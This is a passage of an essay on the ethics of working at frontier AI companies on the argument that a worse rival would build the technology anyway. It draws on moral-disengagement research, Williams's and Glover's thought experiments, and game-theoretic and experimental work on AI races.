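Some people who make software for deepfakes, videos that replace one person's likeness with another's, have made an argument very close to "someone worse" in published interviews. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, interviewed eleven people involved in one such project as developers, moderators or users. They chose the project because its leaders had taken a public stand on ethics. The leaders reject non-consensual pornography, which made up 96 per cent of deepfakes online according to a 2019 study, and ban people who ask for help making it. But the program is open source, so anyone can download it, change it and use it for anything.

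The leaders had discussed a filter that would block pornographic images, and decided against it. Many participants saw no point in one, because users could remove it from the code. One leader feared that a filter would make matters worse, because people would copy the project and everyone would move to a version without ethical guidelines or moderators. Another leader used the replacement excuse when discussing the likelihood that someone had used the program to try to influence an election. He said that they would otherwise have had another app, and that this sort of thing was going to happen whether or not he took part. A third participant compared progress to an unstoppable steam engine.

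These claims were partly true. Other deepfake programs existed, and the leaders pointed to one whose page linked directly to a pornographic website. But another participant thought restrictions would stop a lot of people, because people who want to make such pornography mostly care about the result, not how the software works. So the leaders' prediction was open to doubt, and it supported leaving the program as it was. Some participants argued that more deepfakes would do good by teaching the public not to believe everything it sees, which is a moral justification for the harm as well as the work.

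Two remarks bear on self-sanctions. The interviewer asked a leader how he would feel if somebody used the project for something he disagreed with. "I don’t think I’d feel particularly bad about it", he replied, though it would bother him if the result went viral with the project's name attached. A project leader also said that crash reports sometimes revealed pornographic uses. He needed the reports to improve the software, so he tried not to read those details. Bandura describes officials who avoid knowledge in the same way, such as the American secretary of state who told an adviser, "Just tell me what I need to know", during the Iran-Contra affair.

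The first leader might feel no guilt because he has excused himself, or because he has concluded, perhaps correctly, that he can't prevent the misuse. His words fit both explanations. The sample is also only eleven men from one project, and Widder and colleagues warn that self-reports may explain little about behaviour in its real setting.

Nichol, Halley and colleagues (2022), in *Not in my AI*, interviewed a larger group of 40 people who developed machine-learning tools for American health care, recruited between July 2019 and July 2020, and got more varied answers. The interviewers asked about harms, benefits and regulation but not directly about responsibility, which the developers raised themselves. Some played down the risks. One found it "more scary" that a person can decide on gut feeling than that a computer can decide, and another thought bias was more of a problem for other types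 of technology. Others placed responsibility on the clinician who makes the final decision, the customer who misuses the product or the regulator.

Nichol and colleagues sorted these statements into eight types, none of which is the "someone worse" argument. The closest type compares the product with existing medical practice, which would continue if nobody built anything, rather than with what a worse developer would build. Many of the statements may also be true. A clinician often does make the final decision, and a developer who says so may just be describing the product. Nichol and colleagues therefore say only that the statements resemble moral disengagement, not that the psychological mechanism was at work in anyone they interviewed.

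Nichol and colleagues also found developers who accepted responsibility. One said that if the software wrongly flagged a patient for a distressing treatment, the blame would lie at least partly "on our shoulders". Almost nobody both accepted responsibility and made excuses. This suggests that working in the industry does not by itself produce the excuses, although they do not know what distinguished the two groups.

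Other interviews contain similar exceptions. Erik, whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed, blocked a government contract to automate a university's scholarship decisions, although his own company would have done the work. Griffin found that developers compartmentalise but know they have choices to make, and that many felt they lacked the tools or support to choose well. People who report a dilemma have not silenced their objections. Some may go along with work they dislike because they would lose a lot by resigning and could end their careers by speaking out. That problem is different from moral disengagement and would need a different remedy.

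### What companies have written

Company documents avoid some of the weaknesses of interviews because the people who wrote them were not answering a researcher. In *Moral disengagement in the corporate world* (2009), White, Bandura and Bero examined internal documents and public statements about research from four industries: tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride (a chemical used to make plastic) and those whose dust causes the lung disease silicosis. They coded the texts for each mechanism of moral disengagement and found that each industry had used all but one.

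The study shows that the language of disengagement was common in four industries that did serious harm but were otherwise dissimilar. It had no comparison group of harmless industries, so it does not show how common the language is elsewhere, or whether finding these phrases in a company's documents should raise our estimate of the harm it does. A public statement may also be a plain lie. A tobacco executive who knew that cigarettes cause cancer and denied it to protect sales was deceiving other people, whereas Bandura's theory concerns how people quiet their own consciences.

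### Reasons that follow decisions

Suppose an engineer tells an interviewer that she works at a frontier AI company because a worse one would otherwise win. She may have joined for that reason, or she may have joined for the salary and the interesting problems and picked up the argument from colleagues in her first year. Hagendorff, following the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, thinks the second sequence is usual, because people make moral judgements intuitively and then reason to justify them. Interviewed years after joining, she would give the same explanation in either case.

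If a technologist adopted the argument only after taking the job, it did not persuade her to take it, but it could still be keeping her there by removing guilt that might have led her to resign. The argument could equally be true, and she could have been better able to judge it once she knew the industry. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to know what she thought of the argument before she had anything to gain from believing it.

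They would also need to study staff at leading AI labs. Anthis and colleagues quote one researcher from such a lab, but most of their participants worked elsewhere, as did everyone in the health-care and deepfake studies. Developers of hospital software have little reason to fear that a competitor will cause human extinction, so their failure to mention worse rivals is almost no evidence of how staff at Anthropic or OpenAI think.

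A survey could measure disengagement more directly. Moore and colleagues developed a general measure of people's propensity to morally disengage, which they say predicts a broad range of unethical behaviour. Nobody appears to have published results from such a measure for staff at frontier AI companies, even in 2025 or 2026, when the argument about rivals became prominent. For now, the claim that these people are morally disengaged is based on the similarity between their reasoning and Bandura's mechanisms, and on evidence from other industries.

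### Whether the view calls people liars

Bandura's theory of moral disengagement applies to people who sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and build it anyway. Self-sanctions such as guilt come from standards that a person holds, so a cynic who privately thought AI harmless would have no guilt to avoid. Saying that someone's reasons work as an excuse therefore doesn't imply that they are lying, though it can sound that way.

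Evidence of sincerity therefore does not refute this view. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers commentators who suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products, distract from smaller harms or win regulation that shuts out competitors. He points out that in October 2013 Amodei was debating how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. At that time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and Amodei did not work in technology. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad.

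Alexander gives strong evidence that the fears are not a sales technique. But people who hold the disengagement view already assume the fears are real. They question the step from "this could kill everyone" to "so we should build it first", and someone who took that step could have had the same fears for decades.

Alexander's own account shows how hard that step is to judge. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and he hoped they would cooperate. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that they might build a coalition of AI companies. Hedley told the New Yorker that the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money and win. Someone who saw this could reasonably conclude that cooperation was unlikely and that some competitors were careless.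 The same conclusion would suit someone who wanted to run an AI company. Amodei's early statements show that he feared a race, but not which of these considerations later moved him to enter it.

Staff lower down have similar reasons to find the argument convincing. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to disparage it. Alexander notes that this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Most people would find it hard to risk that much money, and would welcome a good argument for staying, whether or not it was correct.

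Honest reasoning and self-interest can influence the same person. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* suggests that people who sincerely want to make the race safer absorb the opinions of status-seeking colleagues, and so become reluctant to support an international halt. A commenter on the post goes further and says that there is no clear line between the two groups, since biases might account for anything from 1 to 99 per cent of a person's position. The commenter also describes frustrating conversations with people who are unconvinced by the case for extreme danger. The commenter senses that they are comforting themselves, but they answer that they know what their own self-comforting thoughts feel like and that this argument feels different. The commenter thinks both sides can be right, because the comforting thought may concern something else. For example, a researcher at a frontier company might have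 examined very carefully whether the rivals are worse, but never asked how much the researcher's own employer is speeding them up.

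## The view that a worse rival does not excuse taking part

Carlsmith left largely open why anyone may impose a risk of extinction on other people to reduce the total risk. That question concerns premise 5 of the "someone worse" argument, that nothing else forbids us from taking part. Some philosophers and writers on AI reject this premise. They think taking part can be wrong even if someone worse will build the technology anyway and our joining in would make the outcome less bad.

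### George the chemist

The British philosopher Bernard Williams described such a case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to go out to work, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist is not too keen on them either, but he replies that the job and the laboratory will still be there if George refuses. Another young chemist, who has no scruples, will then take the job and probably push the research along with more zeal. The older chemist is offering George the job partly because he is alarmed about this other man.

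Williams in effect stipulates that premises 1 to 4 are true. A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, would say that George should obviously take the job. Williams thinks this answer is wrong.

He objects to a doctrine he calls negative responsibility, which holds that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Consequentialists, including utilitarians, have to accept it because they judge acts only by the states of affairs they lead to. Under this doctrine, if George refuses and the other chemist speeds up the research, George is as responsible for the result as if he had done the extra work himself.

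Williams thinks that a person who lives by this doctrine cannot have integrity. In his sense, people have integrity when they act from the commitments that are most deeply their own, which might be to a person, a career or a cause, such as the abolition of chemical and biological warfare. A utilitarian has to treat such a commitment as one source of satisfaction among many and give it up whenever doing so would increase total satisfaction, which depends on what everyone else is trying to do. George would therefore have to drop a cause around which he may have built his life because a zealous stranger wants the same job, a demand Williams calls absurd.

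Williams argues that George experiences his revulsion as more than discomfort, because it expresses his belief that the work is wrong. If he learns to see it as a discomfort to be managed, he has already stopped thinking as he did. A utilitarian can count George's misery in the laboratory, and will usually find that it weighs little against the other things at stake, but Williams's objection does not rest on that misery. He gives grounds for thinking that a person loses something even by silencing self-sanctions with good reasoning, whereas Bandura's theory concerns people who silence them with bad reasoning.

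### What Williams does not conclude

Williams is much less confident about his second case. Jim, who is on a botanical expedition, arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty people, picked at random after protests against the government. The captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one of them himself, in which case the others will go free. If he declines, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty.

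In Jim's case, Williams thinks the utilitarian is "probably right", though not obviously so. He still wants Jim to take seriously the difference between killing someone and doing something that leads someone else to kill. If Jim refuses, he has not made Pedro shoot, because refusing only leaves Pedro the opportunity to carry out his own intentions. Williams asks why this difference matters less here than in George's case. Perhaps we object to killing people ourselves largely because we object to anyone killing them, and it may also matter that these twenty people are real and standing in front of Jim. Williams does not settle the question, and he says such considerations don't solve practical dilemmas by themselves.

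Integrity therefore gives George a reason to refuse the job without forbidding everyone else to take it. An engineer who never objected to building superintelligence has no such commitment to betray. Carlsmith, who seems to care most about reducing the danger from AI, may have acted with complete integrity when he joined Anthropic.

Williams's examples also assume a certainty that the AI case lacks. In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, he confines the discussion to what he calls a reliable choice, in which it is certain beyond reasonable doubt that refusing will lead to something worse. He adds in a footnote that the more horrible the act, the more probable its good outcome has to be. Jim can see the soldiers and their guns, but nobody at an AI company knows nearly as much about what a rival would do. A person could therefore consistently tell Jim to shoot and an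 engineer to resign.

### Glover on refusals that change nothing

Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, thinks consequences should decide such cases. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Glover (1975) discusses a scientist who agrees that his country should not do research on chemical weapons but points out, correctly, that if he doesn't do it someone else will. Glover notes that this replacement excuse would also cover a hired killer or the supervisor of a gas chamber, since somebody can always be found to do those jobs. Most of us would not take the excuse seriously from such people, but he thinks anyone who judges acts by their results will find it very hard to refute.

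Glover's main answer is to consider more of the consequences of taking the job. Even if somebody else would do the research, a scientist's refusal can make a difference in other ways. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work, whereas the candidate who would get the job instead may not care whether their research is useful. Joining would also make weapons research a little more respectable among colleagues who value the scientist's opinion, and refusing on principle would make it a little less so. Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job and works as slowly as he can without getting sacked. He would have to keep up the pretence for years, and the dishonesty may spread to the rest of his life.

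Williams distrusts arguments of this type. He thinks people accept such remote effects on far weaker evidence than they would usually demand, because the effects lead to the respectable answer. He also doubts that George is prominent enough to set an example to anyone. Glover concedes that most people have little influence, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job.

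George differs from an engineer at a frontier AI company in the way Glover's example of the slow worker illustrates. George would do less harm than his rival because he would do the job with less enthusiasm. The engineer doesn't have to pretend, since a careful company wants its staff to work hard, but the company then gets the full benefit of the engineer's talent. So the engineer can't claim to do good simply by keeping a keener person out of the job, and any good has to come from what the company does with the work.

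If the side effects favour taking the job, anyone who still thinks taking it is wrong needs a reason that does not depend on the overall outcome, such as an absolute prohibition on working on chemical weapons. Glover objects that we would need a very long list of such prohibitions, with no principle for deciding what goes on it. A few broader prohibitions might replace the list, but he complains that their supporters have not even outlined such a system, so nobody can tell what disasters it might require us to accept.

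### Whether clean hands are selfish

Glover takes another possible reason from the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle. Someone who follows it cares about how bad a result is and also about their own part in producing it.

Glover objects that other people suffer so that we can keep our hands clean. He imagines Jim refusing to shoot and explaining that an interesting article by Bernard Williams, which he read before his trip, taught him to keep his integrity even if nineteen more people die. Glover would think better of a Jim who simply couldn't bring himself to shoot. An admirable trait would have too strong a hold on that Jim, and we can admire people's characters while thinking that they chose wrongly. Applied to AI, the objection is that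 a researcher who resigns from the most careful company keeps a clear conscience by raising everyone else's risk of extinction. If premises 1 to 4 are true of that researcher, this is a serious charge.

Glover had described people like Jim as having "a possessive attitude" to their own virtue. Williams agreed that this is a real fault but replied that not every refusal shows it. A self-indulgent person thinks about how generous they are being, when a generous person would think about what somebody needs. But George may be thinking only about the weapons and what they do to people. The phrase "not through me" does not show his motive, because people can say it out of fear, pride or hatred of the thing they refuse to do.

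Williams adds that utilitarians can be self-indulgent too, if they care more about seeing themselves as benefactors than about the people they might help. An engineer who stays at a frontier company because she likes to think of herself as one of the few people who can save humanity has the same fault as a colleague who resigns to feel pure. Williams thinks that giving up a lot for a choice is some evidence against self-indulgence, though people can make sacrifices and still be admiring themselves. By this test, Kokotajlo's willingness to risk $2 million in shares is some evidence that he was not being self-indulgent.

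Williams has a good answer to the accusation of vanity. But he has not answered Glover's other point, that if Jim refuses, nineteen more people die, whatever his motive.

The two philosophers also disagree about when a person can disregard guilt. Glover's example is an atheist who was brought up to go to church and still feels guilty about lying in bed on Sunday morning. The atheist is right to ignore the feeling, and Glover thinks a consequentialist may dismiss some other moral feelings as anomalies too. Williams replies that a lapsed Catholic wants to be rid of the church's claims altogether, but someone who is asked to do a terrible thing for a good reason still stands by their horror of such things. Even a utilitarian usually wants them to keep that horror.

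The case of an engineer who still believes that nobody should gamble with human extinction is closer to Williams's case than to the atheist's. If Williams is right, this engineer should not try to stop feeling guilty, even if staying in the job is justified. Bandura's theory allows this combination, since a person can decide to take part without morally disengaging.

### Complicity

Complicity is responsibility for a wrong that a person contributes to but does not commit alone. It seems that a person can be complicit even if the wrong would have happened without their help. Someone who drives the getaway car for a bank robbery is complicit in the robbery, even if the gang had another driver ready.

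Glover offers one account of how an unnecessary contribution can count, though he does not write about complicity by name. In his story, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one lunch. A week later the bandits have moral doubts about doing it again, until one of them points out that every plate holds a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bean from each plate, no bandit will make a difference that any villager can notice. They do this and leave satisfied that none of them has harmed anyone, but the villagers have again lost all 10,000 beans.

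Glover concludes that when a harm is a matter of degree, we should count a contribution too small to notice as a fraction of the harm, not as zero. He calls this the principle of divisibility. On this principle, each bandit has done a hundredth of the damage, which equals one lunch. Yet no villager's hunger depended on any one bandit, since if one had stayed at home, each villager would have had only one bean to eat.

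The principle is a good answer to diffusion of responsibility. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thousand people contribute equally to a model with a 2 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected number of deaths, meaning the number multiplied by its probability, is 160 million. If the principle extends to risks, each contributor's share is 160,000 expected deaths, which even someone who tuned one component could not dismiss as negligible.

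But the principle does not deal with replacement. Suppose another bandit is waiting to take the place of anyone who stays home. If I refuse to go, he does my share of the damage, and the villagers have no more to eat. Now suppose each plate holds 200 beans, and he would take two from each plate where I would take one. By going, I leave every villager with one more bean than if I had stayed home. This is the strongest objection to an account of complicity based on shares of the harm, and Glover treats "someone else will do it" as a separate problem from that of tiny contributions.

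An account of complicity has to separate being implicated in a wrong from making a difference to it if it is to answer the objection. Williams's distinction between what I do and what others do suggests a way to separate them. If I join a raid on a village, I am one of the people robbing it, and the man waiting to take my place is not. The villagers can therefore hold the robbery against me, whatever he would have done.

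They might also be glad that I came instead of him. These attitudes are compatible, and together they suggest that complicity bears more on what participants must answer for than on whether they should take part. On this view, Askell and Carlsmith are right that Anthropic must take full responsibility for its actions even if its rivals are worse, but a company could accept that responsibility and still have been right to build AI.

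### If every company followed the same rule

Buterin's main objection in his reply to Alexander's "Against SURA" draws on ideas that Buterin says he learned partly from Alexander. One, which Buterin traces to the Golden Rule and to Kant, is to treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. To apply this principle, we imagine that everyone follows the rule we are considering, including people we distrust.

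Buterin also quotes Alexander's distinction between symmetric and asymmetric weapons. Logical debate is asymmetric because, under good conditions, it helps whoever is right, while violence is symmetric because it works as well for bad people as for good ones. A lead in AI is also symmetric, since it is useful to whoever has it, careful or not. Buterin thinks Plan C, in which the careful companies race ahead and use their lead for safety, is the opposite of what Alexander used to recommend.

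The result of the test depends on how we state the rule. "Race ahead if you are the most careful developer" sounds harmless, because if everyone obeyed it perfectly, only one company would race. But a company can act only on its own judgement of who is most careful, so in practice the rule is "race ahead if you believe you are the most careful developer". Several companies can sincerely believe that at once, and under this rule they would all race. Buterin suggests that in the average conflict, the other side may have equally good grounds for thinking itself right.

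EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that Buterin expects confrontation and an arms race if several laboratories adopt this strategy, because each could see the others' decisions as dangerous.

Acting on the "someone worse" argument can therefore help create the competition used to justify it. Suppose one company thinks a rival is careless, so it speeds up to stay ahead. The rival, which thinks the same of the first company, takes this as confirmation and cuts its own testing to keep pace. The first company now has better evidence that its rival is careless. Premises 1 and 2 have become more true for both companies, partly because both acted on them. Glover calls effects like this spirals. In his example of a run on a currency, each person who stops buying it lowers confidence, so fewer people buy it, and confidence falls again. Spirals matter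 to a consequentialist as well, because they are among the effects of what one company does and should count as harm under premise 4.

Glover nevertheless rejects the test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that the test adds nothing once we describe the act fully. For a scientist, the full description is taking a chemical weapons job only when somebody equally qualified would otherwise take it, rather than simply working on chemical weapons. It would make no difference if all scientists did this, just as it makes no difference if one does. We can avoid this result by leaving other people's behaviour out of the description, but then following the test can be disastrous. A country in a nuclear stand-off might conclude that it should disarm because it would be good if every country did, and its enemies might then destroy it.

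Some rules are meant for a world in which other people do not comply, and Alexander wants one of these. He thinks that the careful side should try its hardest to negotiate a mutual halt, but that nobody should press it to stop alone if it fails. His rule would be "offer to stop, stop if the others do, and otherwise continue". This does much better on Buterin's test than "race if you believe you are the most careful", because if every developer followed it and could check on the others, they could all stop.

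If every company's rule is to stop if the others do, they could all continue without breaking it, each waiting for another to go first. A company that follows this rule in good faith therefore has to make an offer that its rivals could accept. If it only says that it would stop if everyone else did, it behaves much like a company that never intended to stop.

### Imposing a risk on everyone

Mowshowitz objects more directly, heading one section of his reply to Alexander "Building a Thing That Might Kill Everyone is Deontologically Evil". Deontologists believe some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences, so on this view a worse rival does not excuse building such a thing.

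Mowshowitz's position is closer to a strong presumption against building than to an absolute ban. He is not a deontologist, although the act still seems to him rather evil in the deontologist's sense. He writes that a person needs "a damn good reason" to keep building, which implies that some reason might be good enough. He is very unsure how likely Plan C is to produce safe AI. He respects those who think it almost hopeless, but they have not fully convinced him.

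A ban on imposing risk is harder to state than a ban on killing. Every driver imposes a small risk of death on pedestrians who never agreed to it, and hardly anyone thinks that this makes driving wrong. But a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anybody has still done something wrong. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, a paper about the moral claims of AI systems, Bradley and Saad (2025) assume that a person can commit a wrong by taking undue risks even if no harm results. If they are right, a company that gambled with human extinction and was lucky would still have wronged everyone alive. But the principle covers only undue risks, and people who make the "someone worse" argument deny that the risk they take is undue.

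Ordinary driving seems acceptable because the risk is tiny, most people share in the benefits, and the public makes the rules through its governments. Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from advanced AI is a double-digit percentage, and the people building it are a very small fraction of those who would die. Even a 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths. Many people would refuse to kill 80 million people for certain, even to save a larger number, so they need to explain why they would accept a gamble with the same expected death toll.

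One explanation is that killing someone for certain sacrifices that person for the sake of others, while the gamble may not. Suppose that the earlier invented figures, 8 per cent for a careful company and 10 per cent for its rival, are risks of extinction, and that one of the two will certainly build the technology. If the careful company builds it, everyone's risk falls from 10 to 8 per cent, and nobody is made worse off for another person's benefit. The company's position then looks more like Jim's than George's. Before Jim chooses whom to shoot, accepting the offer improves the chances of all twenty captives, who would certainly die if he refused.

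In Williams's example, however, the captives understand their situation and are begging Jim to accept. The people AI companies put at risk have not asked for this, and most have had no chance to consider it. A company might answer that they would agree if they knew the facts, but its own staff supply many of those facts, including the judgement that the rival is more dangerous. If the staff have the 8 and the 10 the wrong way round, the company is raising everyone's risk without permission. Coxon's objection to private companies making such decisions alone applies even if the figures are right, because a person can be entitled to refuse a gamble that is in their interest.

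Asking permission would take time, and a less careful rival might not wait. Many people who believe in moral prohibitions make an exception when enough is at stake, a position philosophers call threshold deontology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* discusses it in relation to cases where people seem to have to do wrong for a good end. The entry suggests that talk of dirty hands often combines a rejection of absolute prohibitions with "a certain wistful attachment to their flavour". This description fits Mowshowitz's remark that he is no deontologist but finds the work evil fairly well.

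If extinction is at stake, a threshold deontologist might well allow taking part, since cutting the risk from 10 to 8 per cent would save 160 million lives on average. But someone who thinks imposing the risk is wrong in itself should want good evidence of a clear gain before making an exception. A person who puts the chance that the rival would step in at 85 per cent, just above the break-even point of 80 per cent for these figures, could accept the arithmetic and still refuse, because the expected gain is small and the estimate could easily be wrong.

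## Whether rivals would fill the gap

Williams could stipulate that a keener chemist would take George's place, but an AI company has to estimate what its rivals would do. In June 2026 Anthropic called on developers to set up a way of slowing or pausing their work in case AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage the risks. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026), it warned that a pause by one company or country, without a matching promise from its rivals, could make the world less safe if less cautious developers carried on. Whether Anthropic is right depends on how those developers would behave without it, and on how much its competition speeds them up.

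### A formula for the net benefit

If we measure the benefit of taking part as a fall in the probability of disaster, it equals

d × Δ − α

where d is the chance that taking part puts us in the lead in place of a worse rival, Δ is how much more likely disaster is if that rival leads, and α is the risk we add by making the race faster. The formula applies only if somebody will build the technology whatever we do, which is premise 1. If nobody else would, taking part adds the whole risk of our own project.

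To use invented figures, if d is 0.3, Δ is 5 percentage points and α is 1 point, taking part lowers the risk of disaster by 0.3 × 5 − 1, or 0.5 points. But if the rival is only 2 points more dangerous than we are, taking part raises the risk by 0.4 points. The break-even value of Δ is about 3.3 points, and nobody can measure a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe that precisely.

Suppose three companies are each deciding whether to join a race that others have already started. Each believes it is the safest developer in the world and puts Δ at 5 points, so each expects to lower the risk by 0.5 points, and all three join. At most one can be right. If one is, and the other two are as dangerous as the rivals they would displace, then the Δ for those two is 0. The safest company lowers the risk by 0.5 points, but the other two raise it by 1 point each, so the three decisions together make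 disaster 1.5 points more likely. The increase would be larger if one of those two took the lead from the safest company.

Among companies that consider joining a race, those that overestimate their own safety are also more likely to join than those that underestimate it. We should therefore expect companies that joined because they thought someone worse would take their place to overestimate, on average, how safe they are.

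### Who would lead instead

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, premise 1 is well supported. If the leading company stopped, another would probably match its current models within months.

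But the company that takes over is then likely to be the one in second place, which need not be the most reckless. Suppose, again with invented figures, that if Anthropic left, its place would have an 80 per cent chance of going to a company 1 point more likely to cause disaster, and a 20 per cent chance of going to one 10 points more likely. The average Δ is 2.8 points, so with d and α as before, taking part raises the risk by about 0.2 points. Someone at Anthropic who considered only the worst rival would use a Δ of 10 and conclude that taking part lowers the risk by 2 points.

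Amodei repeats in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build AI first. This is a good reason to oppose a halt by every American company, but a much weaker reason for Anthropic in particular to continue, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still be ahead of China without it.

A careful company with a short lead also has little time to take precautions. In Plan C, as *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes it, the careful companies can pause together only as long as their joint lead lasts. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland (2026) adds in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. If so, Δ could be small even when the rival is much less conscientious,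 because neither company would have time to do what safety requires.

### How a race limits the leader's care

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1, a team regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

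When the teams know one another's abilities, the leader has to limit its care to keep the runner-up from overtaking. Suppose the leader is ahead by L in ability and takes care s, and the enmity is e. The runner-up could accept defeat and earn s × (1 − e) on average, or cut its own care to just below s − L, win, and earn almost s − L. Winning is better whenever s exceeds L/e, so the most care the leader can take without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake is L/e (or 1, if L/e is larger). With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's care is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the enmity is 0.4, the leader's care rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent.

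This result is a problem for the "someone worse" argument. People who accept premise 2 think a rival's win would be very bad, so they have high enmity in the model, and high enmity makes everyone less safe. Their belief could still be true, but a company that persuades its staff and its government that a competitor's win would be catastrophic is probably raising α.

Another team can also increase the danger, because it tends to narrow the gap between first and second place. If abilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap is a third with two teams and a quarter with three. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster then rises from about 67 to 75 per cent. The size of these figures is meaningful only within the model, where a team that takes no care is certain to cause a disaster.

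The model leaves out some of what Anthropic says it contributes. Teams in the model cannot do research that makes safety easier for everyone, and they all have the same preferences, so none is more conscientious than the others. The model gives a reason to expect α to be above zero, but a careful newcomer could still do more good than harm.

### An experiment on racing

There is little direct evidence of how people behave in races like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose between Safe and Unsafe development each round. A Safe choice moved a player forward 1 step. An Unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance that they would suffer a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending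 on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so nobody knew when the race would end.

The researchers preregistered two hypotheses, and the data supported neither. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but players who faced a maximum of 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as those who faced 60 per cent. They also expected players' general appetite for risk, measured separately, to predict who would choose Unsafe, and it did not.

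Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Most consistently, players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the fullest analysis, an opponent's Unsafe choice in the previous round multiplied the odds that a player would choose Unsafe by about 1.8. Players who began with an Unsafe choice were also more likely to make others later. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need testing on new participants before anyone relies on them.

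The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind drives people to take risks. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). It was not significant when the researchers left the players' first-round choices out of the analysis (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest a slight effect in the opposite direction, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

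We also cannot estimate α from the experiment, because every participant had exactly one opponent and there was no comparison group with none or two. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas a company that cuts corners on dangerous AI endangers everybody. People might be more careful when strangers could be hurt, or less careful because they bear only part of the harm.

If people do copy their rivals, much depends on how a race starts. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which the strategies that earn more spread through a population. When the maximum risk was 60 per cent, the most successful strategy was to start with Unsafe and then respond to the opponent's last move. At 90 per cent it was to start with Safe and do the same. Two players who start Safe and copy each other will stay Safe for the whole game, and two who start Unsafe will never stop. (The real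 participants behaved a good deal more erratically than this.)

### Pulling rivals up

Copying could work in Anthropic's favour, because players were more likely to switch to Safe when their opponent had just chosen it. Amodei's "race to the top" relies on something similar. His main defence of Anthropic is that it can make its rivals safer, a benefit we could call b. This is separate from the d × Δ in the formula, because he says a race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The net benefit of taking part is then d × Δ + b − α.

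Amodei's evidence for b comes from recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries a little that candidates mention the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false impression of how much it matters to recruits. That may do no harm if the practice is a good one. The larger gap in the evidence is that Amodei does not say how often the interested companies went on to adopt the practice.

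He concedes that b and α are linked. A company in the lead can do more to improve its rivals' practices, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that a company can still improve them, though less powerfully, when it is not in the lead. Mowshowitz responds that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that it could encourage better practices from behind. He also thinks that the standard Anthropic sets is "woefully inadequate", which would make b small.

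Anthropic could still add to α if it settled for second place, because in the 2016 model a close runner-up stops the leader from taking care. To keep most of b and avoid most of α, it would have to be far enough behind that the leader did not feel hurried, but successful enough that the leader wanted to imitate it.

### Irving's conditional pause

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that describes every company and country as being under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone down together. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute, thinks a single company could do more than the statement suggests.

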